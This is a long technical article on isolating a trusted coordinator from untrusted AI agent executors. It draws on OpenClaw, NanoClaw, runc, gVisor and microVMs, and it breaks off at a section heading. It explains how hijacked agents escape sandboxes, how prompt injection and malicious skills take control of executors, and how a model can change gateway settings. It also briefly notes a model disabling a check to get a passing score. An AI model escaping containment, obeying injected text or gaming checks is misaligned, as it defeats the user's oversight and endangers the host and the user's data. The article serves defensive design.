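# Separating a coordinating host system from untrusted AI agent executors on one machine: design, trust boundaries and failure modes

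## What the coordinator and the executors are, and what can go wrong between them

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that carries out what the model writes. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an ordinary program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file, searches the web or runs a shell command. The model takes in a list of messages and descriptions of the tools, and puts out text, which may name a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software reads that text, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again, until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit. *Linglong Agent Service* (2026), a design that keeps agents'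 reasoning in one place and spreads the execution out, approximates each model call as a random function that takes messages and tool descriptions and returns a message and tool calls. The surrounding software changes files and sends messages outside that function, by running the tools.

A builder can therefore choose where those effects take place. In the simplest installation, one process under the user's own account holds the loop, the chat connections, the passwords and the shell, so any command the model writes runs with the user's full authority. The builder can instead split the agent, on the same computer, into a trusted part that keeps the passwords and the rules and one or more untrusted parts that run the commands. The operating system or the processor isolates each untrusted part.

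The *host machine* is the physical or virtual computer that everything runs on, including its operating system and the user's files. The *coordinator* is the trusted software that receives requests, holds policy and credentials, and starts and directs the executors. An *executor* is a contained unit that runs an agent or its commands and that the rest of the system treats as untrusted. It is usually a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host machine's kernel (the core of the operating system), or a microVM, which is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A *trust boundary* is any point where data or requests pass between two sides with different authority and have to be checked.

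Names for the coordinator and executors vary. OpenClaw, an agent system introduced below, has a gateway and sandboxes, while other products have a hub and spokes. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes twelve open-source agents built for security testing, uses the terms orchestrator and workers. One coordinator with several executors forms a *federated layout*. Here, "federated" does not refer to federated learning, in which many machines jointly train a model without sharing their data, or to cooperation between organizations.

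Much of the public evidence about such systems comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, answers through their chat apps and acts on their files and accounts. It appeared in November 2025 and had over 360,000 GitHub stars by the following May, according to Pirch and colleagues. Its failures are unusually well documented, with 647 security advisories on its public list by late August 2026.

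### One request, there and back

An example workstation runs one coordinator and three executors. The mail executor reads and drafts email. The web executor fetches and summarizes pages. The code executor edits files and runs tests in a single repository. The coordinator holds the mail password, the key for the model provider and the token for pushing changes to the repository's server. The user types into a chat app on their phone, "The date test has failed since Tuesday, please fix it."

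1. The message reaches the coordinator from outside the machine, which is the first trust boundary. The coordinator checks the sender against the accounts that the user has paired or approved.
2. The coordinator collects the session's history, relevant memory and the tool descriptions, adds the request, and sends the whole list to the model, which often runs on a provider's servers.
3. The model's reply comes back as text that asks for the test suite to run. This is a boundary too, and an easy one to overlook, because the reply arrives over a connection that the coordinator opened itself. The coordinator has to check that this session may use this tool with these arguments.
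4. The coordinator hands the command to the code executor. Anything that crosses here may stay on the other side for good, so the command and the repository files go in and the push token stays behind.
5. The tests download a package from the internet and print an error log. The executor has now crossed the boundary to the network, and it holds code and text that strangers wrote.
6. The log returns to the coordinator, over the same boundary as in step 4 but in the more dangerous direction: the least trusted part of the system supplies input to the most trusted. The coordinator must read the log as data, append it to the message list and go back to step 2.
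7. Once the model signals that it is done, the coordinator sends the answer to the phone. Pirch and colleagues note that the message list also contains tool results and intermediate reasoning, some of it sensitive, so the outward trip needs a check as well.

Some products run the whole agent loop inside the executor, which requests model calls from the coordinator, but the trust boundaries stay much the same.

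In many real installations, several of the boundaries in the diagram don't exist. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for autonomous agents, describes the March 2026 version of OpenClaw as a single long-running process that contains the gateway, the model controller, the tool execution engine, the add-ons and the messaging interface. Pirch and colleagues found the same in many agents of this type: model output, tool execution, memory and file access share one trust domain, and the rules may be only sentences in a prompt. OpenClaw can move execution into a sandbox, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default. Commands then run on the gateway's host without anyone's approval, so steps 4 and 6 don't cross a boundary.

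### Why the executor counts as hostile

Trouble usually enters at step 5. Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction, such as an email paragraph addressed to the assistant instead of its owner. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that filters and training have not ended the problem because they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that the attack may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases, can be.

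Prompt injection was still an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, after another year of work, according to Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may just repeat the same one.

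A filter that caught every injected instruction would still miss some attacks. Pasquini and colleagues deceived agents without injecting any instructions, and got their own code to run in the agents' working environments almost every time. The agents used models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenClaw calls its add-ons skills, and a skill the user installs can include its own programs. A malicious skill in the web executor can therefore run an attacker's code there without deceiving the model or making it misbehave. *ASTELD* reports that ClawHub, the project's open marketplace, had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026. The scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills that February.

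Failures can also occur without an attacker. A model may misread a path and delete the wrong directory or, having been trained to pursue a passing score, disable the check that prevents one. Pasquini and colleagues argue that designers should treat the adversary as the worst case of such misbehavior, since hallucination or misalignment can accidentally lead to the same commands that an attacker would induce on purpose. They conclude that a system that stays contained under attack also withstands these accidents. This holds for damage outside the executor, but an agent with write access to a repository inside it can still wreck that repository by mistake, and isolating the executor won't prevent that.

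*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for confining agents, states the assumption most bluntly: "AI agents will eventually be lured to become malicious." It adds that agents are capable of sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism. This is a very useful design rule because nobody has to work out why a bad command appeared before stopping it, though it is too pessimistic as a forecast about a particular mail assistant on a given day. The drawback is that an executor with almost no privileges is nearly useless. Lu and colleagues concede this when they put downloaded scripts in a further sandbox inside the agent's own, which is pointless under their assumption, to delay the agent becoming malicious.

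### The threat model

The attacker controls something an executor reads, such as an email, a web page, a file in the repository, a package or a skill. The attacker then gains everything inside that executor, including its files, its processes, any secrets left there and any network access it has. Pirch and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the full source code and default configuration, which is only realistic for open-source software. The attacker does not start with an account on the host machine or physical control of it, and cannot impersonate the user's paired phone.

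An attacker who controls an executor may then try to compromise the host, obtain the coordinator's credentials or take over another executor. Host compromise is the most serious of these. It means that the executor can run code, or read or change protected data, on the host machine outside its container or virtual machine. Taking over another executor can also expose private data. For example, an attacker who hijacks one executor through a malicious web page could use a second executor to read the user's email. In ten of the twelve tools that Pasquini and colleagues examined, an attacker who controlled the executor could go on to compromise the host, even with the tools' optional protections switched on. Three of those ten had no sandbox.

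The trusted computing base is all the code whose failure would break the protection of the host machine. It includes the coordinator, the isolation software and, for containers, the host's kernel. Lu and colleagues assume that the software and hardware enforcing their rules have no vulnerabilities, but admit that no such software or hardware exists. They also leave out denial of service and leaks through the processor itself, such as Spectre. That exclusion is harder to accept when three executors share one machine.

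The user is also trusted, as is everyone the user lets in. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools. It advises deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where the agent may act, and only then considering the model, on the assumption that someone will manipulate the model.

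Under a threat model like this, a hijacked agent is an expected event. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that when the developers of NanoClaw, another agent system, were told of successful attacks, they replied that nothing had failed because the attacker's commands stayed inside the container. The OpenClaw project likewise closes reports of prompt injection that don't bypass a policy, login or sandbox. This position is coherent, but it protects users only as well as the sandbox contains the agent. With sandboxing off, the attacker's commands run directly on the user's own machine.

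Nor does a sound wall protect what is already inside it. Lu and colleagues write this as two rules. Let $P(e, \text{Agent})$ be the set of permissions that the agent has over an item $e$, let $C$ be the agent's context, and take a sensitive file $e_f$ and an outbound network socket $e_s$:

$$\text{Read} \in P(e_f, \text{Agent}) \Rightarrow e_f \in C$$

$$\text{Write} \in P(e_s, \text{Agent}) \wedge e_f \in C \Rightarrow \text{Leaked}(e_f)$$

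Designers should assume that an agent has read any file it is allowed to read, and that the contents have leaked if it can also send data. For the mail executor, this means assuming the whole mailbox has leaked, unless something restricts where the executor can send.

### Three older ideas

Security engineers faced most of these problems fifty years ago on machines shared by many users. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. On the example workstation, it prevents the web executor from seeing the repository and the code executor from seeing the mailbox.

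*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. Anderson assessed a Honeywell operating system of the time against these requirements. Most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. In a federated layout the coordinator does much of the reference monitor's work, so the same requirements apply to it. An executor must not be able to write to the coordinator's files or reach the host machine without going through the coordinator. Keeping the coordinator small is harder, since it tends to accumulate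 chat connectors, plugins and a web interface.

A confused deputy is a component that has some authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial timesharing system that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Each piece of code worked as intended, but the compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so that the debugging output could only go where the user had the right to send it.

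The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and the coordinator can become one too whenever it acts on what a model or an executor sends. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes an example. The model could change the OpenClaw gateway's own settings through a tool, and a guard blocked changes to sensitive settings using a list that developers maintained by hand. As the number of settings grew, the list became incomplete, so a hijacked model with access to the tool could make lasting changes to how the gateway ran commands or forwarded credentials.

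Saltzer and Schroeder also had a rule for this, which was to list what is permitted and never what is forbidden. If something legitimate is missing from a list of permissions, it gets blocked and somebody soon complains, whereas nobody notices in normal use when a gap in a list of prohibitions lets something through.

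## Dividing authority between the coordinator and the executors

A builder can start dividing authority by applying Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about permissions. Each executor begins with none, and the builder grants only those its work requires.

### From a list of assets to a division

The builder first lists the assets, meaning anything an attacker would want to read, change or use. On a personal machine these are the user's files, the credentials, the chat connections, the policy (which people, tools and destinations the system allows), the agent's memory, the logs and the ability to start executors. For each asset, the builder asks what an attacker would gain by taking over the coordinator or executor that holds it.

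A connection often gives an executor more access than its task requires. In an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *NanoClaw* (2026), Gavriel Cohen, who created the NanoClaw agent system, said that the connector most people use to link an agent to WhatsApp logs in as the user, so it can reach every group and contact. While debugging OpenClaw, Cohen found that it had saved the messages from all of his groups in a plain text file, although he had added the agent to only one. If an executor held that connection, anyone who hijacked the executor could read all of the user's conversations. The connection therefore belongs in the coordinator, which can forward messages from one group and ignore the rest.

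The power to start executors is easy to overlook because it isn't data, but whoever starts a container chooses which host directories appear inside it. An executor with this power could start another one with access to the user's whole home directory. Control of policy is just as valuable, since an executor that can edit its own permissions can grant itself any of them. NanoClaw's *Security model* describes two precautions against this. Each agent can read but not edit its own configuration file, and the list of extra directories that agents may use is stored where no container can reach it.

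Some assets have to be split between the coordinator and the executors. The code executor needs files to fix a test, but it can work with one repository instead of the whole home directory. The mail executor's work requires the mail password, but the coordinator can use the password on its behalf. The coordinator needs its own copy of the logs, because an attacker who controls an executor can rewrite any logs stored there. Memory is the hardest to place. An agent that can't write notes for itself is much less useful, but a hijacked agent can write notes that mislead every later session.

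An attacker who takes over the coordinator gains everything. Moving an asset into the coordinator protects it from the executors, but any plugin or file parser that moves with it becomes part of the trusted computing base. If a builder moves too much, the coordinator becomes a large program that handles hostile input while holding all the passwords.

### Four layouts

Running everything in one process is convenient because every tool works and every file is accessible, but only the program's own checks protect the user's files from a hijacked model. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds the model, found that products running tools directly in the host process more often rely on filtering commands or asking the user to confirm them. However, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding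 agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

A builder can put that whole application inside one container or virtual machine. This protects the rest of the computer from every part of the application, including add-ons the builder forgot about. However, as OpenClaw points out, it doesn't separate the parts from each other. On the example workstation, a malicious package downloaded by the tests could read the mail password, the push token and the model key, because all three would be inside with it. The layout suits an agent that has one job and few secrets.

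OpenClaw makes this point in a comparison with a rival product, Hermes Agent, whose security policy calls the operating system the only security boundary against an adversarial model. The two positions are compatible. OpenClaw acknowledges that Hermes can also send commands and file operations to a separate environment, and a single sandbox can serve as an outer layer. For example, a user can run NanoClaw's coordinator and all its containers inside one virtual machine, which protects the physical computer while the containers protect the parts from each other.

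Another option is to keep the agent loop in the coordinator and run only the commands in an executor. The credentials then stay on the trusted side, and the coordinator receives each tool call before it runs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says such a loop should treat the model's reply as a request, never as a decision.

How much this protects depends on which tools run in the executor. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* warns that the agent's own tools for reading, editing and writing files act directly on the host machine with the user's privileges. A list of forbidden paths has to keep those tools away from the user's keys, and such lists tend to have gaps. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a sandbox to put everything behind one boundary. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* documentation for release 2026.6.9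 lists file tools as well as commands among what its sandbox contains. Two products advertised as sandboxed can therefore protect quite different things, so a reviewer needs a list of every tool and where it runs.

The last option is to put a full agent, including its loop, in each executor. The coordinator passes messages, keeps the credentials, and starts and stops the executors. An attacker who hijacks the web agent gets its files and history but not the mail agent's. Checks inside the loop can't be relied on for security, because an attacker who runs code in the executor can change or bypass the loop. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that he assumes an agent can reach anything in its own environment, however hard he tries to prevent it.

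Each of these layouts still needs a policy, even with a sandbox. In the survey, every product that isolated execution in containers also had a policy engine (code that decides which actions to allow), compared with 23% of the other products. A container limits what a command can access, but something still has to decide whether the mail executor may send a particular message.

### OpenClaw's trusted gateway

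OpenClaw can keep the loop in its coordinator, the gateway, and run commands elsewhere. The gateway holds the chat connections, settings, credentials, policy, memory and session records. With the default Docker settings, an executor has no network access, can't write to its own system files and runs as an ordinary user without special privileges. While a sandbox is active, OpenClaw rejects any call that requests the host machine instead. If a call explicitly requests a sandbox and none exists, the call fails rather than running on the host.

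None of this applies until the operator turns sandboxing on. OpenClaw describes the default installation as a personal assistant for one trusted operator and calls hardening "deliberate configuration". The operator can run one command to see where execution really happens and another to check for weak settings.

What stops working in the sandbox helps explain the default. Package installation fails because it needs network access, which the sandbox lacks, as well as a writable system and an administrator account inside the container. The standard image doesn't include Node, which many skills require. The agent gets its own empty workspace unless the operator shares the real one, and sharing it read-only disables the editing tools. On the example workstation, the test run would fail while downloading its package, and the user would have to loosen the sandbox or build a custom image before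 the agent could fix anything.

OpenClaw also has a middle setting that sandboxes group chats and other secondary sessions but leaves the user's main chat on the host machine. This is a reasonable precaution against strangers in a group. It does much less against prompt injection, because the user probably asks for summaries of emails and web pages in the main chat, and any attacker's text arrives with them. OpenClaw's documentation describes an "elevated" mode, which the operator can enable to run commands outside the sandbox.

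OpenClaw also acknowledges that each gateway is a single trust domain. According to OpenClaw, any agent that has tools and runs without a sandbox can by default list, read, search and message the sessions of every agent on the gateway. Sandboxed agents can reach only their own sessions and those they started, but unsandboxed agents can still see their transcripts. If the mail agent ran in a sandbox and the web agent didn't, an attacker who hijacked the web agent could read the mail agent's conversations. Operators can narrow this access in the settings. For users who don't trust each other, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways, ideally under separate operating system accounts or on separate machines.

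The rule is sensible for people but fits agents less well, because the web agent reads text from strangers even when all the users trust each other. Plugins that run inside the gateway also weaken the division, because OpenClaw doesn't sandbox them and each one the operator installs has the gateway's authority.

### NanoClaw's container per agent

Cohen (2026), who started NanoClaw, argues in *Don't trust AI agents* that allowlists and confirmation prompts inside an application assume that the agent isn't trying to get around them. NanoClaw therefore isolates agents from the start, giving each active session its own Docker container with the full agent loop inside. A single host process acts as the coordinator and handles chat connections, message routing and the containers themselves. Docker (2026) also announced an option to run each agent in a microVM.

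According to OpenClaw's documentation for release 2026.6.9, each agent gets its own container by default once sandboxing is on, and a shared container is optional. Cohen also writes that OpenClaw's sandboxed agents all share one container, which is out of date, if it was ever correct. NanoClaw still differs from OpenClaw in that its containers are on by default and the agent loop runs inside them.

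In *NanoClaw V2*, Cohen (2026) explains why he put the whole agent in the sandbox instead of checking each tool call. Deleting a project directory looks dangerous but is only cleanup if the agent has just created it, and a command that looks harmless can do damage in the wrong context. NanoClaw therefore lets the agent act freely inside the container and applies controls where something leaves it. This is a good argument about files that exist only in the executor, but it doesn't solve the problem for outgoing emails or refunds, which depend on context just as much. For those, Cohen relies on a person's approval, though he concedes that people approve requests without thinking when given no context and that an interruption every few seconds ruins productivity.

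His other reason is size, because a reference monitor has to be small enough to analyze. Cohen counted about 400,000 lines of code in OpenClaw and about 3,000 in NanoClaw, while VentureBeat put NanoClaw's core logic at 500. Both NanoClaw figures predate the April 2026 rewrite and leave out Docker and the credential store, which a user also has to trust. They also leave out Anthropic's agent software, which is fair because that software runs inside the container, so a flaw in it should compromise one agent and not the whole machine.

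NanoClaw gives up built-in features to stay small. Cohen accepts an addition only if most users need it. Users who want anything else change their own copy of the code, usually by having a coding agent follow written instructions. He admits that some users with modified copies have struggled to install updates, which can delay security fixes. Containers also use memory and processor time. In the project's stress test, a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory ran about 200 agents at once, but Cohen expects a machine with two processors and 8 GB to run only eight or ten. To save resources, NanoClaw shuts down idle containers, by default after 30 minutes, so an agent has to ask the host process to wake it for scheduled tasks. Shutting down a container loses little work because everything the agent saves is in host directories that outlast the container, according to NanoClaw's *Container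 lifecycle*.

NanoClaw's *Isolation levels* explains that a user assigns conversations to agent groups, and that all sessions in a group share files, memory and credentials even though each has its own container. If a stranger's chat and a private chat belong to the same group, a file the agent saves in one is readable in the other. Only putting the chats in separate groups prevents this. Even then, a hijacked agent can destroy its own workspace, make requests with any credential its group may use, and send an attacker's messages to any chat it normally serves.

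### Assets on the example workstation

Cohen recommends splitting agents by sensitivity. A research agent gets internet access but no private data, and an agent that acts on private data gets no internet access. The web executor fits the first description well. The mail executor is harder to place because a mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. Splitting the agents can't separate the two, so the builder has to deny the mail executor the power to act on what the messages request. It can write a draft, but the coordinator sends it only after the user approves.

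The table below applies the test to every asset, with the agent loop in the coordinator as in the walk-through of the date test.

| Asset | Coordinator | Mail executor | Web executor | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's files | Chooses what to share | None | None | One repository, read and write |
| Email | Fetches messages, sends approved drafts | Messages for the current task, drafts | None | None |
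| Mail password | Holds and uses it | None | None | None |
| Push token | Holds and uses it | None | None | None |
| Model provider key | Holds and uses it | None | None | None |
| Chat connection | Holds it | None | None | None |
| Policy | Enforces it; only the user edits it | None | None | None |
| Memory | Stores it, separately for each executor | Notes about mail | None | Notes about the repository |
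| Logs | Keeps the full record | Current task only | Current task only | Current task only |
| Starting executors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Network | Model, chat, mail and repository servers | None | Public websites | Package downloads |
| Attacker's gain if this side falls | Everything in the table | Mail from the task, false drafts | Fetched pages, false summaries | The source code, and changes to it |

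The last entry for the code executor is more serious than it looks because the user will probably run the repaired program on the host machine, outside any executor. A hostile change to the repository can therefore compromise the host without any flaw in the container. The coordinator keeps the push token because an attacker who could push directly could also deliver the change to everyone else who uses the repository.

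The web executor has access to almost nothing worth stealing, but its summaries go back to the coordinator and may then reach the mail executor. Denying an executor access to assets protects those assets, but it doesn't make the executor's output trustworthy.

### Moving the agent loop across the boundary

If the builder moves the loop into each executor, as NanoClaw does, several rows of the table change. Each executor has to call the model, so the coordinator must either forward those calls or hand over the provider key. The conversation history also moves, so an attacker who takes over the code executor can read everything the user has said in that session. OpenClaw limits this exposure in a feature that sends coding work to a disposable cloud machine. For each turn, the machine receives a limited part of the conversation, and its credentials expire after ten minutes. The permanent transcript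 stays on the gateway. A local executor could work the same way.

Moving the agent loop into the executor also means the coordinator can no longer see individual tool calls. When the loop runs in the coordinator, the coordinator can refuse a call that would edit the test file and keep a reliable record of it. When the loop runs in the executor, the coordinator can control only what crosses the boundary, so protecting the test file requires making it read-only in the executor. The loss is limited because, even with the loop in the coordinator, a malicious package could run commands inside the executor that were not part of any tool call from the model.

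In exchange, running the agent loop in the executor limits what a hijacked model can reach. A loop in the coordinator runs next to the credentials, and a model that follows an instruction hidden in a test log can call any tool the coordinator offers to that session. The OpenClaw flaw that let a model change the gateway's settings was of this kind. A loop in the executor has no such tools unless the builder deliberately provides them. The coordinator also no longer needs code to assemble prompts and interpret test logs.

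Anthropic has tried both arrangements in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine and kept the credentials in the host's keychain. No process outside the virtual machine had the authority to let a command run outside it. Claude Code does have such a process, and an injected prompt or a tired user can cause it to run a command outside the sandbox. But Cowork stopped working entirely if its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, so that the agent could still answer the user and help find the fault, and left code execution inside.

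Anthropic judges that the move had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls which files and network destinations the agent's code can reach. That reasoning is convincing for code that runs inside the virtual machine. But Anthropic separately moved local tool servers (add-on programs that give the agent extra tools) out to the host, partly because some need to work with other programs there. The virtual machine doesn't confine those servers, so Cowork's protection now also depends on which ones the user or an administrator has installed.

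Red Hat compares the same two arrangements for agents on a cluster of servers. A shared loop gives the operator one place to enforce rules and a single audit trail, and clients never hold the tool credentials. It is also a single point of failure for every agent that uses it, and the identity of the agent that made a request may be lost unless the loop passes it along. Red Hat suggests choosing by how long the work lasts and who owns the loop, so that short requests use the shared loop and long-running agents keep their own.

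The example workstation could follow that advice and use both. Summarizing a page or drafting a reply takes a few model calls, so the coordinator can run those loops itself and check every tool call. The code executor may work for hours and would probably use an existing coding agent that runs its own loop. The workstation's owner would then rely on the limits on that executor, and on reading the changes before running them.

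## Choosing how strongly to isolate each executor

To fix the date test, the test runner in the code executor has to open a file in the repository. Software outside the executor must check that request and fetch the data, and an attacker who finds a flaw in that software may be able to read any file on the host machine. Isolation mechanisms differ mainly in how much of this checking and fetching they leave to the host's kernel.

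### Restrictions on an ordinary process

A program gets nearly everything it needs from the kernel through system calls, which are requests such as "open this file" or "connect to this address". Linux has two features that let a process give up some of this access. With seccomp, the process installs a filter, and the kernel refuses any call that the filter doesn't allow. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments but can't look up the file name that an argument points to, so it can block all network connections but can't confine a program to one directory. Landlock can do this. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and the access it needs to each, and neither the process nor any program it starts can widen the list later. macOS has a comparable feature called Seatbelt.

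*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's agent runtime, OpenShell, combines seccomp and Landlock. A small process starts the agent, uses seccomp to intercept its attempts to open connections, and passes them to a supervisor that applies the user's policy. The same process uses Landlock to limit which files the agent can access.

Under these restrictions, the host's kernel checks the test runner's request against the rules and then fetches the data itself, so any kernel code that the permitted calls can reach has to be correct. The restrictions use very little time or memory, and the user's own tools keep working because the agent runs on the same system. Most of the difficulty is in writing the rules. Lu and colleagues point out that Linux has two nearly identical calls for opening a file, and another that copies a file straight to a network connection and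 so needs permission both to read and to send. A builder who overlooks any of these calls leaves a gap in the rules.

### Containers and the flaw in runc

Kernel namespaces restrict a container's view of files, other processes and the network, while control groups cap its memory and processor time. When the test runner opens a file, the host's kernel still handles the request, but it looks for the file in the container's view instead of on the whole disk. Docker adds a seccomp filter by default. Containers start quickly, run at nearly full speed and let the builder install Linux packages without changing the host, so they barely hinder an agent's work.

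Container isolation depends on correct code in the runtime as well as the kernel. The runtime is the program that sets up the container's view of the system and starts the first process in it. Docker and many other products use a runtime called runc, whose developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2024-21626, in early 2024. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) attributes the flaw to a leaked file descriptor, which is a handle that a program receives when it opens a file or directory. The descriptor referred to a directory on the host, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's file system. This was possible even though the container's restricted view was intact, because the kernel checks permission when a program opens a file or directory, and any process that holds the descriptor afterwards can keep using it.

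Every executor started by an affected version of runc had this weakness, however carefully the agent's developers had written their own code. The fix also came from outside the agent software, and a new release of that software may not include a new runtime, so a builder needs to know which runtime starts the executors and who updates it. If the container had been running inside its own virtual machine, the leaked descriptor would have led only to that virtual machine's directories.

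Mac users often run containers inside a virtual machine without having chosen to. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker Desktop and similar products run them in a Linux virtual machine. An attacker who escapes from a container lands in that virtual machine first, with access to any folders the user has shared with it.

### A kernel in user space

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the executor and the host. It is an ordinary process that reimplements much of the Linux system call interface. When the test runner asks for its file, gVisor intercepts the call, interprets it with its own code, and then makes a much narrower set of calls to the host's kernel to fetch the data. An attacker has to defeat gVisor first and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

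Intercepting each call takes time. The delay matters little to a program that mostly computes, but more to one that opens thousands of small files, as package installers do. Some software also needs kernel features that gVisor lacks. Abdollahi and colleagues also cite earlier research that found vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

Lu and colleagues built ClawLess on gVisor after comparing it with the alternatives. They rate Docker high on compatibility, ease of deployment and interaction with the host, but low on security. They rate gVisor high on all four. Virtual machines rate high on security, but only medium on interaction and low on ease of deployment. To support the security ratings, they cite ten-year counts of entries in CVE, the public catalog of known flaws. Docker had 37 entries, five of them with severity scores above 9 out of 10, while user-space kernels such as gVisor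 had one.

These counts are weak evidence about the risk of an escape. Many more people use and examine Docker than gVisor, so researchers would probably report more flaws in Docker even if the two were equally sound. The catalog usually lists flaws in runc and the Linux kernel under those names, so a count for Docker can omit flaws that allow an escape and include unrelated ones. In 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began to assign numbers to almost any bug fix that might affect security, which multiplied the kernel's entries without making it less secure. The only source that Lu and colleagues list for the comparison is a page about Docker. gVisor may well deserve its higher rating, but the better argument for it is that an attacker needs two flaws to escape instead of one.

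The low deployment rating for virtual machines doesn't apply to a personal workstation either, because the owner already has the privileges needed to set up a virtual machine. Lu and colleagues base the rating on the need for these high privileges, which they call infeasible in the cloud. That may be true for a customer who rents a restricted server, but cloud providers themselves rely on small virtual machines.

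ClawLess adds a policy layer to gVisor. The builder writes rules about files, processes and connections, an automated solver checks that they don't contradict the security requirements, and a compiler turns them into checks on individual system calls. Small programs loaded into the host's kernel carry out those checks. The most useful rule takes time into account. The static rules count a readable file $e_f$ as leaked if the agent also has an outbound socket $e_s$, whereas this rule lets the agent hold both permissions until it uses the first:

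$$\text{Read} \in P(e_f, \text{Agent}, t) \Rightarrow \Box\, \neg\, \text{Write} \in P(e_s, \text{Agent})$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "at all later times", so once the agent has read the file at time $t$, it can't send anything out. The code executor could download its packages first, then lose network access when it opens the private source code. This works less well for an agent whose loop runs in the executor, because each call to the model is an outbound message. The rule would cut the agent off from its model unless the coordinator relayed the calls.

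Lu and colleagues report no measurements of ClawLess's speed and no attacks on it. The programs it loads into the host's kernel also add to the trusted computing base. Linux has a verifier that is supposed to reject unsafe programs of this type, but Abdollahi and colleagues cite studies that found logic errors in it.

### MicroVMs

In a microVM, the test runner's request goes to the executor's own Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. If the file is on the microVM's virtual disk, the guest kernel finds it there. If the file is in a folder shared with the host, the guest kernel sends a request through a virtual device to a program on the host, which opens the file and returns the data. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of only the microVM. To escape it, the attacker needs a flaw in the processor's virtualization features, in the hypervisor that uses them, or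 in the host programs that implement the virtual devices. Those programs need much less code than a full kernel, which is the main security argument for a microVM.

Each microVM needs memory for its own kernel and a moment to start, and shared folders are slower than local ones. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on the same benchmark, so it is hard to say how this overhead compares with that of gVisor or a container.

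*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for coding agents on macOS and its limitations. The microVM runs a stripped-down Linux kernel on Apple's virtualization framework, so the agent can't build or test native Mac applications and lacks some Mac command-line tools. Prasakis also tested whether a program in the sandbox receives a notification when the user edits a shared file on the host. These notifications failed in SideKernel and in all four rival products tested, so a tool that reruns the tests after every edit may not run when the user edits a file on the host.

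SideKernel's design separates two boundaries. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and the host machine, and protects the user's other files and programs. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and all other computers, and keeps the agent from attacking them or sending out what the user has shared with it. The distinction is useful because stronger isolation mostly improves the south boundary. Even a perfect microVM lets a hijacked agent publish the repository if it has open internet access. For the north boundary, SideKernel offers a switch that blocks all outgoing traffic except calls to the model provider, and turning it off requires the user's approval.

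Prasakis accepts some risks for convenience. SideKernel automatically shares the folder the user starts it from, so the agent can read, change or delete anything there. It also makes any network port that a program opens in the sandbox available on the host, so a malicious agent can run a service that the user's other software can reach. The case for such compromises comes from an informal survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, only 26 currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had, including 21 who had never considered it. Sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary programmers, since many respondents worked in security.

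SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of usability features, as did Docker's microVM product, while the other three products passed 12 each. Prasakis, who wrote one of the products, designed and ran the tests, which check only whether a feature exists and don't measure security. Prasakis did not measure SideKernel's effect on speed or memory, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. SideKernel gets a good boundary from Apple's framework, but the file sharing, port forwarding and approval prompts around that boundary are new code.

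### Virtual machines that the processor protects from the host

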